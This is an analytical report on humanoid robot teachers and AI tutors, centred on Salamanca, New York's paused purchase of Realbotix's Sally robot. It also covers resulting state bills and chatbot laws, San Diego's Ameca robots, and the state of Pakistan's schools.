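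Altus staff ask each pupil for three words to describe the robot before and after meeting it, and the most common word is "creepy". Some pupils no longer use it by the end, which suggests that they get used to Ameca. That is encouraging, but a robot at this price should achieve more. Rambo also hopes that meeting one will inspire a child from a poor family to become a robotics engineer. Test scores could not confirm that within a few years, and a cheaper robot that pupils could take apart might inspire them just as well.

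Ameca has four "personas": Sage the teacher, Ari the college and career planner, Lexi the translator and Remi the wellness coach. Wayne Holmes, who studies AI in education at University College London, told Voice of San Diego that he found the idea of a robot giving mental health support frightening. Rambo described a much smaller job for Remi, such as giving tips to a pupil who is nervous about exams, and said staff would never have it talk to a pupil who was upset about an argument with a parent. But a conversation about exam nerves can quickly turn to problems at home. Altus's best protection is probably its rule that pupils are never alone with the robots.

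The school also had to decide whom Ameca could impersonate. Engineered Arts had restricted impersonation because it could lead to inappropriate content, but relaxed the limits when Altus asked. Its engineers still ruled out people likely to say offensive things, such as the convicted fraudster Martin Shkreli, but allowed "gray areas" such as the rapper Tupac Shakur and former president Bill Clinton. When impersonating Tupac, the robot described Tupac's songs only in vague phrases about struggle and hope, which would teach a pupil less about him than reading one of his lyrics.

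Rambo said that Ameca does not record data and that its memory is wiped after every interaction. Wiping the memory prevents the robot from following a pupil's progress, but it also leaves much less data to protect. The text of pupils' questions presumably still goes to ChatGPT's developer, however, and Altus has not explained what happens to it there.

Holmes said there was no independent evidence at scale that such tools were effective or safe. That is fair for robots like Ameca but too sweeping for AI tutors on screens, which researchers have tested in randomised trials with hundreds of pupils. Neil Selwyn of Monash University in Australia argued that AI gives teachers extra work, such as fixing glitches, correcting mistakes and entering lessons. The Tesla lesson supports his argument, since it used both a dean and a robot to teach two pupils. One of the robots has also had a series of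 minor technical faults.

Altus insists that it will not replace people. On a Voice of San Diego podcast, McWhinney was sceptical of such promises and said that "these sorts of systems do supplant teachers". Nobody has reported a lost teaching job at Altus, though. Pupils are more likely to miss out on other help the money could have bought. Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested tutors, mentors from the pupils' own communities or healthy snacks.

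### How Salamanca came to buy a robot

The superintendent, Mark Beehler, also hoped to expose pupils to technology they would not otherwise see. He told Marcelo that Salamanca's pupils usually have to travel one to two hours to see anything of the kind. About 79% of them are economically disadvantaged, and 32% identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, according to Manno. Beehler thought that banning AI was pointless because pupils find ways around most rules, and that schools should teach them to use it properly.

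The purchase began when a former colleague of Beehler's met an investor at a dinner and talked about bringing Realbotix's robots into schools. Beehler was cautious at first because the company was new to education and the district was new to robots, but he found Realbotix willing to adapt its products. He told Marcelo that Realbotix was a natural fit because its robots already came with Woz Ed, the Steve Wozniak curriculum that the district uses. He did not mention comparing Realbotix with other suppliers.

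The school board approved the purchase in June. Realbotix (2026) told investors about it on 24 June, calling Salamanca the "flagship deployment" of a broader education plan. The district announced it on 10 July, according to the Post-Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026). In its headline, Realbotix called Sally the first humanoid robot in an American school district. Altus already had its Amecas by then, but it is a charter network, not a school district, so the claim may be technically true.

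The district paid $57,590, 39% less than the $95,000 list price of Sally's model, and the real discount was larger because the sum also bought Optio. A company that wants a first school to show to others has reason to charge a low price, but the next school will not have the same bargaining power.

The pilot was to start with pupils in the AI and robotics courses. Manno reported that the district would expand to other high school classes if the pilot succeeded, but Realbotix had already announced a planned expansion to about 500 high school pupils in the autumn term, when the pilot was due to start. A district of 1,300 pupils probably has no more than about 500 in its high school, so Realbotix's plan would in effect give everyone there the software within months.

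That expansion applied to Optio, which could run on many laptops at once. If Sally gave ten-minute turns for five hours a day, 500 pupils would each get one about every 17 school days. The whole purchase cost about $115 for each of those 500 pupils, compared with $15 a year for the Khanmigo programme in Tennessee.

### The company behind Sally

Realbotix only recently began making robots. It used to be Tokens.com, a Toronto company that helped customers use cryptocurrency to rent "digital land" in the metaverse, an online virtual world. In 2024 it bought the business behind RealDoll, which had been making realistic sex dolls for decades, and changed its name. *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union* (Gould, 2026) gave the reported purchase price as $16.7 million.

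Kiguel told Mitchell (2026), in *Realbotix makes transition from novelty to embodied AI*, that RealDoll's creator, Matt McMullen, had started adding mechanics and AI to the dolls but needed money, which Kiguel had. Mitchell dated the purchase to July 2024, while Manno dated it to April. The parties may have agreed to the deal in April and completed it in July.

The parent company, Realbotix Corp., now has two subsidiaries. Realbotix LLC makes robots for schools, hospitals and hotels. Intima LLC sells adult products and owns 86% of RealDoll. In a July 2026 statement, Realbotix said the two subsidiaries shared no employees, facilities or technology, and that the robot business had about 25 employees, all hired in the previous two years.

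The companies may well work separately today, but their technology shares a history. One of the three patents that Mitchell listed for Realbotix's faces covers a doll head with magnetically adjustable contours. That patent does not make Sally a modified sex doll. Kiguel said the company's robots were incapable of physical intimacy, and Realbotix told Marcelo that Sally was "newly manufactured" for education.

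A district might reasonably care more about who gets its money. A Realbotix spokesperson told Manno that a planned deal would separate the robot and doll businesses "at the ownership level". The deal, announced in February 2026, would merge Realbotix LLC with Onconetix, a Nasdaq-listed biotechnology company, in return for shares. But Realbotix told its shareholders in May that the parent company would keep 75–90% of the robot business. Brownell (2026) noted in *Toronto’s Realbotix is splitting its adult and family-friendly robot businesses* that the parent would also keep the doll business. It would therefore still control both, although outside investors would own part of the robot business.

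The merger's expected completion has also been delayed from September or October to the fourth quarter. The merger was still only a proposal when Onconetix agreed to lend Realbotix LLC money on 14 September.

Salamanca would have depended on a very small supplier. Realbotix reported that its robot business took in $132,000 between April and June 2026, and Sally and Optio were worth 44% of that amount. The parent company lost about $1.7 million in the same period. Start-ups often lose money while they grow, but a school that expects to use a robot for five years needs to know who would repair it and update its software if the company failed. In August, after Salamanca had paused its plan, Kiguel still listed "a deployment in education" among the company's projects.

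In February, Realbotix's prices ran from $20,000 for a torso to $125,000 for the full-bodied F-Series, plus $199 a month for businesses that wanted monitoring, according to Mitchell. It is unclear whether Salamanca would have had to pay a monthly fee too. In November, Realbotix began taking orders for Echo, a range of armless tabletop robots. *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (Thompson, 2026) describes four models. A school could buy at least four Echo robots for what Salamanca agreed to pay, and it might not lose much by going without arms, since there is no good evidence that a robot's arms help pupils learn.

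### What Sally and Optio were for

Sally had a panelled body, and the company's robots are easy to take apart. Kiguel told Mitchell that an owner can remove a faulty hand and post it back for a replacement, or change the face and wig to make a different character. Replacing parts by post would be convenient for a school hours from the nearest robotics engineer.

Realbotix also sells robots with cameras in their eyes, which Kiguel said can tell whether a person looks happy or sad. Salamanca's version was to have no facial recognition or recording, but that doesn't rule out cameras, because a robot can use one to follow a speaker's face or guess a mood without recording anything or identifying the person. Nobody explained whether Sally's eyes would have working cameras.

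Optio was the more useful of the two as a tutor, because pupils could use it at any hour for homework help, lessons or translation. It was also meant to help teachers plan lessons and adapt them for different pupils. Realbotix said the constant availability and personal attention would suit neurodiverse learners, a group that includes autistic and dyslexic pupils, but offered no trial results to support this.

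Sally could add a physical presence in the classroom, so that a teacher could ask it a question in front of everyone. The robot was to draw on each pupil's earlier conversations with the Optio avatar, which would give it something to talk about with them. Sally would rely on Optio for much of what it knew about the pupils, but Optio would work almost as well without the robot.

The robot makes more sense as something to study. Beehler told Marcelo that pupils could learn how to maintain it, load approved content and find faults. Pupils cannot learn how a mechanical face works from a laptop avatar. This is the best argument for putting Sally in a robotics course, but it would not apply to most of the 500 pupils. On its product page, *AI-Enabled Robots*, Realbotix declines to disclose which language models it started from or how it adapted them, so even robotics pupils might not have been able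 to study Sally's AI, though they could have studied its motors.

### Whether the safeguards fit together

The district's promises about the internet differed. Beehler described a closed system with no internet connection, but the Salamanca City Central School District promised in its announcement only that the robot "does not search the internet" and sends no data to Realbotix. Both promises could be true even if the robot sent every question to a remote computer. According to Marcelo, the robot could not use "unvetted generative AI services", which would still allow a vetted one.

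Sally could have run offline, since Realbotix lets customers connect a model that runs on their own computer. But that would have been unusual for the company. In February, Mitchell reported that Kiguel mostly used other companies' AI and relied on the safety practices of suppliers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Realbotix's claims about languages are also hard to reconcile with a closed system. In July 2025, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the company's Aria robot could speak 15 languages and more than 147 dialects with help from cloud-based software, which runs over the internet. On its product page, Realbotix said its AI could converse only in English, because Microsoft's Azure cloud service could not match lip movements to other languages. Kiguel then promised Salamanca's pupils translation in more than 100 languages. The product page may have been out of date,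 and an avatar can translate text without moving its lips. But a school that was promised both 100 languages and no internet should ask to see the translation work offline.

The promise not to collect personally identifiable information was the weakest. Several of the features could not work without information about individual pupils.

| Planned feature | What the system would need | What remained unclear |
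|---|---|---|
| Continuing yesterday's conversation | The pupil's code and a transcript or summary | How long the district would keep it, and who could read it |
| Alerting administrators to flagged words | The words, the code and a way to match the code to a name | Who would see an alert at night |
| Feedback on photographed homework | The photo, at least until the avatar replied | Whether the system would then delete it |
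| Using the avatar at home | A login, and a network connection unless everything ran on the laptop | Where the software and records would be |

A code protects a pupil's privacy better than a name if a stranger gets hold of the records. But staff would need to know whose code it was to help a pupil in danger, so the district would need a list matching codes to names. Realbotix told Marcelo that pupils would log in through the district's existing systems, which would already hold such a list. Under American federal rules on pupils' records, a student number is itself personally identifiable information.

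In Kiguel's example, a pupil says to the robot, "Hey, I'm student number 1234", and the robot offers to pick up where they left off. Everyone nearby would hear the number, and another pupil could then use it and perhaps hear about someone else's homework or worries. A laptop login or a card reader would be safer.

Home use would force the district to give up at least one of its promises or features. There are three obvious ways to set it up:

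- If everything ran on the pupil's laptop, no internet connection would be necessary. But Sally would not know about last night's conversation until the laptop was back at school, and an alert about self-harm would have to wait until morning.
- If the laptop connected to a server at the school, the records would stay under the district's control and alerts could go out at once. The server would then be reachable over the internet, so the system would no longer be closed in the ordinary sense.
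- If an outside company hosted the software, it would be easier to maintain, but pupils' words would leave the district.

The second is probably the best choice. It would fit what Realbotix later said about encrypted information under the district's control, but not the statement that the avatar had no internet connection. WKBW's *Salamanca City Central School District puts robotic AI-teaching assistant on hold* (2026) reported Beehler's statement that the platform had safeguards for pupils' data. The district did not publish a description of where the data would go.

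If the alert software only looks for certain words, it will flag harmless messages and miss worrying ones. A robotics pupil might ask how to "kill" a frozen program, while a pupil in distress might write only that nothing seems worth doing any more. A language model could judge the whole sentence and would probably do better. Realbotix has not published the list of flagged terms or any count of missed and false alarms. Pupils and parents would also need to know that staff might read what pupils write, and some pupils would then say less.

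The district also promised that Sally would not generate answers "beyond its approved knowledge base" and would reply "I don't know" to anything else. The avatar's advice to Kiguel about bullying was far better than "I don't know", but it is unlikely to have come from a robotics textbook. Pupils could also ask for lessons on topics they chose. The approved material therefore probably guided the language model without strictly limiting it.

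Beehler went further in the company's press release, saying that the tool "removes the risk" of inappropriate, inaccurate or biased information, which no known safeguard does. Avoiding some subjects may even hinder teaching. For example, the robot was to avoid discussing violence, which would be difficult in a history lesson once the software had spread beyond the robotics course.

The district was still working on these matters when it paused the project, citing the need for stronger privacy agreements with the state.

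### How the district meant to judge the results

Beehler told Manno that the district would measure success mainly through comments from pupils and teachers. Realbotix planned to measure pupils' engagement, their mastery of concepts and any reduction in teachers' workload, but it did not explain how it would do so or what result would count as failure.

Comments can reveal practical faults. Pupils could have told the district within a week whether Sally interrupted them, spoke too fast or unnerved them, and teachers could have said whether the lesson plans saved time. Altus learned most of what it knows about Ameca from comments.

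But pupils cannot reliably judge from a helpful conversation how much they will remember. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot would have had good reason to praise it, yet they did worse on the test. In Salamanca, the first group would have been pupils already taking robotics or AI courses, who are more likely than most to enjoy a robot, and their early comments would have partly reflected its novelty. If they liked the whole package, the district could not have known whether the reason was the $95,000 robot or the software on the laptops.

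The planned expansion offered the chance of a much better trial at little extra cost. The district could have drawn lots to give Optio to half of the 500 pupils in the autumn and the other half in the new year, then given everyone the same test, without AI, in January. With 250 pupils in each group, it could reliably have detected an effect size of about 0.25, or a somewhat smaller one if it adjusted for earlier grades. The district would then have learned whether Optio was worth keeping, though very little about Sally.

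## The objections, the pause and the proposed New York laws, July to December 2026

The Salamanca district paused its plan two weeks after announcing it on 10 July 2026, though no law required it to. State legislators have since introduced three bills against robot teachers, and none has passed. New York enacted two laws on children and chatbots that autumn, one of which could restrict what Sally and its avatar say to pupils.

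### Two weeks in July

The plan got little attention until Manno's article of 14 July. Two days later, the Alliance for Quality Education, an advocacy group, criticised it in *AQE Responds to Plans for Humanoid Robot at Salamanca High School* (2026). On 20 July, Beehler defended it on local television. He told Beam that Sally would start in one classroom in August and that only teachers and the top two grades would get the software.

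Beehler presented the plan to the school board on 21 July, the day of SAMAA TV's article. When the district posted a recording on Facebook, residents argued about it in the comments. The state teachers' union, New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), publicly opposed the robot on 23 July.

The next day, Betty Rosa, the state education commissioner, wrote to Beehler. Her staff had met with the district that week, but she was still worried about how a humanoid robot would affect a high school classroom. Gould reported that Rosa said officials would watch for legal, instructional, safety and privacy problems and any other "unforeseen consequences".

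Hours later, the district put the project on hold. It said it was working on "enhanced student data privacy agreements" with the state and would keep talking to residents. The timing suggests Rosa's letter was the main cause, though she had not ordered a pause. Kiguel told Manno that Realbotix would respect any decision the school made.

The district's stated reason suggests that a privacy agreement could end the pause. Such an agreement would not settle Rosa's wider concern about whether a machine that looks human should be in the classroom at all. Melinda Person, president of the union NYSUT, made the same point in an open letter released on 27 July, *Letter to Commissioner Betty A. Rosa* (2026).

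The pause is the last reported development in the project. Nobody seems to have reported whether Realbotix finished or delivered Sally, or whether the district cancelled the contract or asked for a refund. It is also unclear how much the district paid. One version of Manno's article said it had paid the $57,590, while a longer version said only that the board had approved that amount.

### The "tutoring platform"

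In the letter, Rosa also pointed out that the district had denied that the robot had any role in delivering instruction, although a recent presentation to the school board had called it a "tutoring platform". Tutoring a pupil is part of a New York teaching assistant's job, so it counts as instruction.

One possible innocent explanation is that the district was using the name Sally for both the robot and the avatar on pupils' laptops, and meant that only the avatar would tutor. Beehler told Beam that Sally would act "sort of as a tutor, after hours for students". A robot in a closed school cannot do that, so he must have meant the avatar.

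The denial that Sally would teach doesn't fit Beehler's Arduino example, in which the robot does the explaining. It would have been more accurate to tell Rosa that the robot would do some teaching, with a teacher in charge. The denial also weakened the case for buying Sally, because the district could then justify the robot only as a machine for pupils to study.

### Pupils' data

The district could have published factual answers to many of Person's questions about data. She asked who had checked that no data would leave the school, how long the system would keep conversations, who could read them and whether parents could have them deleted. She also asked whether Realbotix would have to report a data breach immediately.

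Another question was whether "closed system" meant no internet connection at all, or only no live connection to Realbotix. Beehler had partly answered this on television, saying the data would stay on campus on a "cloud server". A cloud server is usually off campus and reached over the internet, so he may have meant a server in the school that pupils' laptops could reach from home, which would mean the system was not fully closed.

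Person doubted that identification codes would do much to hide pupils' identities in such a small school. She was probably right, because the first group was going to be small and staff could easily identify a pupil from a few remarks about their family or sports team.

She also asked whether anyone had verified that Sally lacked facial recognition, which the state's education department has banned in schools since 2023. The district could have had an independent technician inspect the robot's cameras and software before pupils met it.

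Person overstated her case when she wrote that no existing law or rule "required a single question to be asked first". She cites the facial recognition ban in her own letter, along with Section 2-d of the state's Education Law, which covers pupils' data. But she seems to be right that no rule required the district to ask whether a humanlike robot should teach.

### The link to sex dolls

Person wrote that a robot from a company "associated with sex dolls" did not belong in a classroom. Before the union spoke out, Beehler said on television that Realbotix does not make companion dolls. He compared the robot to his phone, which he could use to look up something inappropriate or to watch a church service.

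The comparison is a fair response to worries about what Sally might say, but not to a parent's objection to giving public money to a corporate group that owns most of RealDoll. A parent could hold that objection even if the robot worked perfectly, so no test would settle the disagreement.

Teenagers can look up Realbotix as easily as reporters did, and their jokes might also disrupt lessons.

### Replacing people, and the cost of a person

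Beehler said repeatedly that Sally would not replace anyone. "Teaching is a human-to-human process," he told Marcelo. Nobody has reported that the plan would have cut a job, and a seated robot could not have supervised a class. Joplin Ficek, who left the school in 2024 and works at a daycare centre, objected because she thought the district should hire more people who would put in effort for the children.

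Person argued that the price of the robot would pay for a certified human assistant "at no additional annual fee". This is wrong, because an assistant needs a salary every year. Sally also came with a subscription of nearly $2,000 a year, according to her letter. The total over five years would be about $67,000, or $13,400 a year before repairs. That is much less than a full-time salary.

At $25 an hour, for example, $13,400 would still pay for an assistant for about three hours every school day. In trials, tutoring by people has a somewhat larger average effect than AI tutoring, and there is hardly any evidence for robots like Sally. So although Person's arithmetic was poor, a part-time assistant would probably have been the better purchase if the aim was to raise pupils' marks.

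She also asked in her letter what Sally would do if it witnessed something that school staff must report to the authorities. The planned alerts could easily miss it, while a human assistant might notice a change in a pupil who said nothing.

### The plan's supporters

George Borrello, the state senator for Salamanca, supported the plan. He told Manno it could provide tutoring to families who couldn't afford a private tutor, and get more pupils interested in science and technology. Young people tend to leave the area after high school, and he hoped such investments would show them they could have well-paid technology careers there. He also thought the robot would make pupils, teachers and parents more comfortable with AI.

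His argument about tutoring works well for the avatar, which every pupil could use at home, but is weak for a single robot. His argument about careers fits the robot better, but nobody has shown that meeting a humanoid robot changes what teenagers later study. Altus still hopes to find out in San Diego.

Ryan Schaaf, who teaches educational technology at Notre Dame of Maryland University, was optimistic too, as long as teachers monitored and guided pupils' conversations with the AI. Some residents agreed. Tina Nephew, who has three children in the district's schools, told WKBW that the robot might be "something really cool" for them. Another parent, Makayla Eschbor, called it a waste of money and doubted that pupils would use it after a month. The district could have tested her prediction of a novelty effect by counting conversations each week.

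### Objections from the reservation

Sierra Abrams, a local parent, learned of the plan from a district Facebook post. She told Manno that the community already had environmental problems and that bringing AI into the schools was "contradicting everything we believe". The article doesn't say whether Abrams belongs to the Seneca Nation, and it quotes nobody from the Nation's government, so her view may not be the Nation's position.

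The district's claims about Sally's low electricity use may be true of the robot itself, but training its AI also used electricity, probably in a data centre. The claims also deal only with the environment, so they won't persuade Abrams if she objects to AI in schools because of what her community believes.

Zakiyah Shaakir-Ansari of the Alliance for Quality Education described a pattern of using underserved pupils as "guinea pigs" for untested ideas. She also said that schools often tell parents, especially those from minority communities, about decisions only after making them. Beehler argued that Salamanca's isolation was a reason to bring new technology there. A remote district does have more to gain from a robot that its pupils couldn't otherwise see, but Salamanca could have asked parents before the board approved the contract in June.

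The Post-Journal reported that the district said it had loaded the software with historical information about Salamanca. It is unclear whether anyone from the Seneca Nation reviewed that material. Because the city is on Seneca land, this would be an obvious thing to check before pupils ask the robot questions.

Person also criticised the decision to make Sally look like a fair-skinned young woman in a district where roughly a third of pupils are Native American. Gould reported that pupils had helped design the robot and chosen that look. If so, the district did consult some pupils, but nobody explained how many took part or what choices Realbotix gave them.

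### Attachment to a machine

Person asked what would happen if a pupil became attached to Sally, and whether any independent child psychologist had reviewed it. Beehler and Kiguel did not mention such a review in their replies to reporters.

There is good reason to ask this about Realbotix, which is best known for "companion robots" meant to relieve loneliness. In *Robots*, an interview published on 23 November, Kiguel told Koetsier (2026) that the company's AI "builds a connection with the human", remembers people's likes and dislikes, and should be available as a "friend or caregiver" on a laptop, tablet, phone or robot. He was describing the company's products in general, and Salamanca's version was supposed to steer every conversation back to education. But the same interview covered tutors for schoolchildren, and Sally was also going to remember earlier conversations.

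Recent studies of children with talking robots provide only indirect evidence about attachment. The four-year-old who thought ELLA didn't want to talk to him shows that a young child can read feelings into a machine. The pupils with ABii robots did not quickly lose interest in them, but that doesn't mean they were attached to them. These children were also much younger than Salamanca's pupils. The San Diego pupils' most common word for Ameca was "creepy", which hardly suggests affection, though Ameca looks much less human than Sally would have.

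Teenagers' experience with companion chatbots may be more relevant than any of this. According to a press release from Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the New York State Senate's technology committee, such chatbots had "led to tragic outcomes". Companion chatbots have no body, and people can talk to them alone at any hour. They are therefore more like the avatar than the robot, which pupils would have met in a classroom with their teacher and friends. The risk of an unhealthy attachment was probably greater with the laptop avatar, although most of the public argument was about the silicone robot.

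A school could look for early signs of the problem by asking pupils each month whether they would tell the avatar about a worry before telling an adult, and whether they had talked to it late at night about anything other than schoolwork. If the share of pupils answering yes to either question rose steadily, the school would have a reason to restrict the avatar, even if marks were improving.

### The three bills

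The state's education department told WKBW that it was preparing guidance on AI in schools, but that any change in the law was up to legislators. Three of them introduced bills within six weeks of the pause.

Shelley Mayer, who chairs the Senate's education committee, introduced S10671 on 29 July. According to Humanoid.guide's *New York bill would ban AI humanoid school robots from teaching*, Mayer had read the New York Focus article and called the plan a "glaring mistake of judgment". The bill, *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to humanoid robots* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require every school district and charter school to adopt a written policy on humanoid robots that bans AI-enabled ones from teaching, tutoring, giving "educational support", marking work, or performing any other teaching duties of a teacher or teaching assistant.

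Carrie Woerner's A11693, introduced on 2 September, is the Assembly version of the Senate bill and has the same wording (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to humanoid robots*, 2026).

Under these two bills, pupils in a robotics class could take Sally apart, repair it or load new material into it, but Sally could not explain an Arduino board to them, because that would be tutoring. It also probably couldn't remind a teacher what came next in a lesson, since the ban covers helping to "facilitate" instruction.

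Neither bill would ban the laptop avatar. Both mention "artificial intelligence avatars" in their titles, but the ban applies only to a "physical robotic device". A court might use a title to interpret an unclear phrase, but this phrase is clear and does not cover a face on a laptop. Legislators may have dropped avatars from the text and forgotten to change the titles.

The omission fits one of Mayer's stated aims, to preserve other classroom technology. But in a justification quoted in the Post-Journal's *Bans on robot teachers introduced* (2026), Mayer also wanted to keep out AI "designed to mimic empathy, conversation, and companionship", and the avatar can mimic all three. A company could therefore obey this law and still sell schools the avatar without the robot. The avatar would also be easier to sell widely. In his November interview, Kiguel offered an on-screen tutor for $5 a month,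 which would come to $25,000 for 500 pupils over a ten-month school year.

Mayer also argued that such robots could confuse young children and pupils who struggle to tell real relationships from artificial ones. That is plausible for a five-year-old but less so for most of the 16- to 18-year-olds in Salamanca. The bills would apply to all ages and make no exception for special education. Milo, the robot for autistic children, might be exempt if it only followed a script, but a version that used a language model to give lessons would not be.

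Yudelka Tapia's A11662, introduced on 31 July, goes much further. Its text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to human-led instruction* (2026), would also cover private schools and stop schools from buying humanoid robots for teaching spaces, with a few exceptions. One exception allows a robot's "temporary presence or operation" as part of a course in robotics, AI or a similar subject, but the robot could not answer "instructional questions".

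That would be hard to apply to Sally. Suppose a pupil testing its speech recognition asks, "What is an Arduino board?" Sally's answer is probably legal if the pupil is only testing the microphone, but illegal if the pupil wants to know. Keeping Sally in the classroom for the whole school year might not count as "temporary" either.

Tapia's bill would also restrict the avatar. Schools could use AI only as a supplement, under the "direct supervision" of a certified educator. Pupils doing homework late at night don't have that supervision. Schools also could not keep conversations after a session ended, so neither the avatar nor Sally could continue the previous day's discussion.

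This would protect privacy well, but if the system warned staff that a pupil had mentioned self-harm, a counsellor might be unable to read the conversation the next morning. Teachers also could not check a week of answers to see how many were wrong. Keeping the records for a short period, and allowing only a few named people to read them, would keep most of the protection and avoid both problems.

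None of the three bills appears to have moved beyond its first committee. S10671 went to the Senate's Rules Committee on the day Mayer introduced it and was still there in early September, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10671* (2026). The other two went to the Assembly's education committee. They arrived late, since New York's legislature does most of its work between January and June.

The two-year legislative term ends on 31 December 2026, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. The sponsors or other members would have to reintroduce them in 2027 under new numbers. Reintroduction would also be a good time to decide whether to add avatars to the text or remove them from the title.

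### The chatbot law that passed

On 28 October, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on AI companions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators had been working on it since January, long before the argument about Sally spread beyond the district. The Senate had passed it by 60 votes to 0, with Borrello voting in favor. Person's letter had noted the 60–0 vote and asked whether the robot would be legal under the law.

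The law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers far more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI system that people talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes both Sally and the avatar. It does not ban such systems for under-18s, but it prohibits twelve kinds of feature. Several of them could affect a robot tutor:

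- suggesting that it is human, is alive or has human emotions;
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the pupil, or is an authority figure;
- flattering the pupil;
- using personal or health matters that the pupil mentioned in an earlier session.

The last of these covers only information about the pupil's health, well-being or personal life, so Person described it too broadly as a ban on using what a child said in previous sessions. Sally could probably still say, "Yesterday we were working on your circuit," but it could not bring up yesterday's conversation about bullying.

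Kiguel's demonstration of the avatar shows how hard the other limits might be to follow. When he said he was being bullied, the avatar replied, "I'm really sorry that happened to you." The reply is kind, but a strict reader could call it a claim to have feelings. The avatar could avoid the problem by skipping the sympathy and advising the child to tell a trusted adult. A robot sold as a "teacher's assistant" might also imply a professional relationship just by introducing itself.

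An exemption for research or technical help applies only if the system cannot respond on other subjects, so an avatar that talks about bullying would not qualify.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. The law applies to the "operator" that provides the AI, most obviously Realbotix. It is less clear whether a public school district could also count as an operator, because the definition mostly lists businesses.

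Some of this vagueness was foreseeable. The Business Council, a business lobby, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover educational tools. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, said that several categories in the signed law were still broad or undefined. The attorney general can write more detailed rules, and schools would benefit from a plain statement about tutors.

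The table shows how the bills and the new law would most likely apply to a pupil under 18. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Use | S10671 and A11693 | A11662 | AI companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils repair or program Sally | Allowed | Allowed if temporary | Allowed |
| Sally explains an Arduino board | Banned | Banned | Allowed if it doesn't pose as a person or teacher |
| The avatar explains it at home | Not covered | Banned without direct supervision | Allowed on the same condition |
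| The avatar recalls yesterday's homework | Not covered | Banned | Probably allowed |
| The avatar recalls yesterday's bullying | Not covered | Banned | Banned |

### The ban on chatbot toys

Hochul signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys on 24 November at a toy shop in Harlem. The ban covers making, distributing and selling toys with built-in chatbots that connect to the internet, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). It takes effect after the holiday shopping season.

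The ban would not have stopped Salamanca. Its sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, described it in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* as a pause on toys for small children while a state task force studies the risks. Salamanca's robot is life-sized and meant for a high school, and the ban covers making and selling such toys, not using them in class.

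A small talking robot for a kindergarten is a harder case. The New York State Legislature's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* defines a chatbot toy as one with an embedded "AI companion". A cuddly robot that chats with children about their day could well fit that definition, even if the manufacturer called it educational equipment, while one that only ran spelling quizzes probably would not. A school that wanted either would do well to get the seller's legal position in writing, because the ban could make it illegal for anyone in New York to replace the robot.

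## What Pakistan's schools use, and what a robot would cost them

No government school in Pakistan seems to have a robot teacher. In 2025 and 2026 the federal and provincial governments adopted cheaper options, mainly a new school subject and software that helps teachers plan lessons. Many of their schools have no electricity to run a robot, and nearly a quarter of primary schools have only one teacher.

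### Pupils, teachers and electricity

About 25 million Pakistani children are out of school, though the official figures conflict. A minister told the National Assembly that the number was 25.37 million for ages 5 to 16 (The News, *Over 25m children out of school, NA told*). A report by the Pakistan Institute of Education and its partners put it at 26.2 million (Naqvi 2026, *26.2m children out of school, 13.4m girls, says education report*). The institute published both figures about a week apart, according to *77pc of 10-year-olds Unable to Read and Understand Simple Text, Reveals Report*, an article on the website State of Children.

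The number is lower in a household survey by the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics (2026), which found that 28% of children were out of school, down from 30% in its previous survey. Pakistan has roughly 70 million children aged 5 to 16, so 28% would be about 20 million. Dawn reported a much steeper fall, from 38% in 2023, but that probably compares two different sources. Dawn also reported that Punjab's rate fell from 32% to 21%, while The Express Tribune reported that it was 21% in both household surveys.

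Pakistan's public schools had 32 pupils per teacher in 2023–24, according to State of Children's *Pupil–Teacher Ratio (PTR) in Public Schools*. Punjab had 36 and Balochistan 20. Balochistan's low ratio probably reflects its many very small schools, since 41% of its primary schools have a single teacher. The share is 45% in Sindh and 24% nationally, according to State of Children's *Pakistan Education Statistics 2023-24*. In these schools one adult has to teach several grades at once, so a tool that could usefully occupy one grade while the teacher helped another would be welcome.

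A robot would often have to work without mains power. Only 59% of Pakistan's primary schools have electricity, and only 21% of those in Balochistan do, according to Profit's *Pakistan's education spending drops to 0.8% of GDP* (2026). Dawn's figure of about 65% covers all schools, including secondary schools, which are better equipped.

Internet access is rarer still. State of Children's *Use of Technology in Classrooms* gives 2023 figures from ASER, a survey of rural education: 14% of rural government schools had internet access, with 7% of primary schools and 43% of secondary schools connected. Its table gives the same numbers for Punjab and the whole country, which cannot be right when every other province is at 7% or below. Either way, a robot that needs Wi-Fi, as Miss Aini does, would be useless in most of these schools. By contrast, the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics found internet access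 in 70% of households, up from 34%, so many pupils could reach an AI tutor more easily on a parent's phone than in class.

There is little money for equipment. Profit reported that education spending fell by 23% to PKR 962 billion in the year to June 2025. Some or all of that fall may not be real, because the official financing report behind the State of Children article on ten-year-olds' reading counted only nine months of spending, July 2024 to March 2025. If the PKR 962 billion covers the same months, spending at that pace would reach about PKR 1,280 billion over a full year, slightly more than the previous year's PKR 1,251 billion. But salaries take 94% of education funds, according to Naqvi, which would leave about PKR 58 billion of the PKR 962 billion for everything else, from roofs to textbooks.

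### Lessons about AI

In January 2026 Pakistan's National Curriculum Council finalised an AI and robotics curriculum for grades 1 to 12. It covers robotics design, automation and the ethics of technology, according to CW Pakistan's *Pakistan Introduces AI And Robotics Curriculum For Grades 1 To 12* (2026). Children up to grade 5 have lessons without exams. Pupils in grades 6 to 8 choose between AI and computer science, and older pupils can take AI as an elective.

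Islamabad's schools were due to start teaching AI in April. Elsewhere, the provinces decide whether to adopt the curriculum, because the constitution leaves education to them. An education ministry official quoted in State of Children's *Islamabad Schools, Colleges to Teach AI from Next Academic Session* expected the provinces to adopt it, since they had helped write it.

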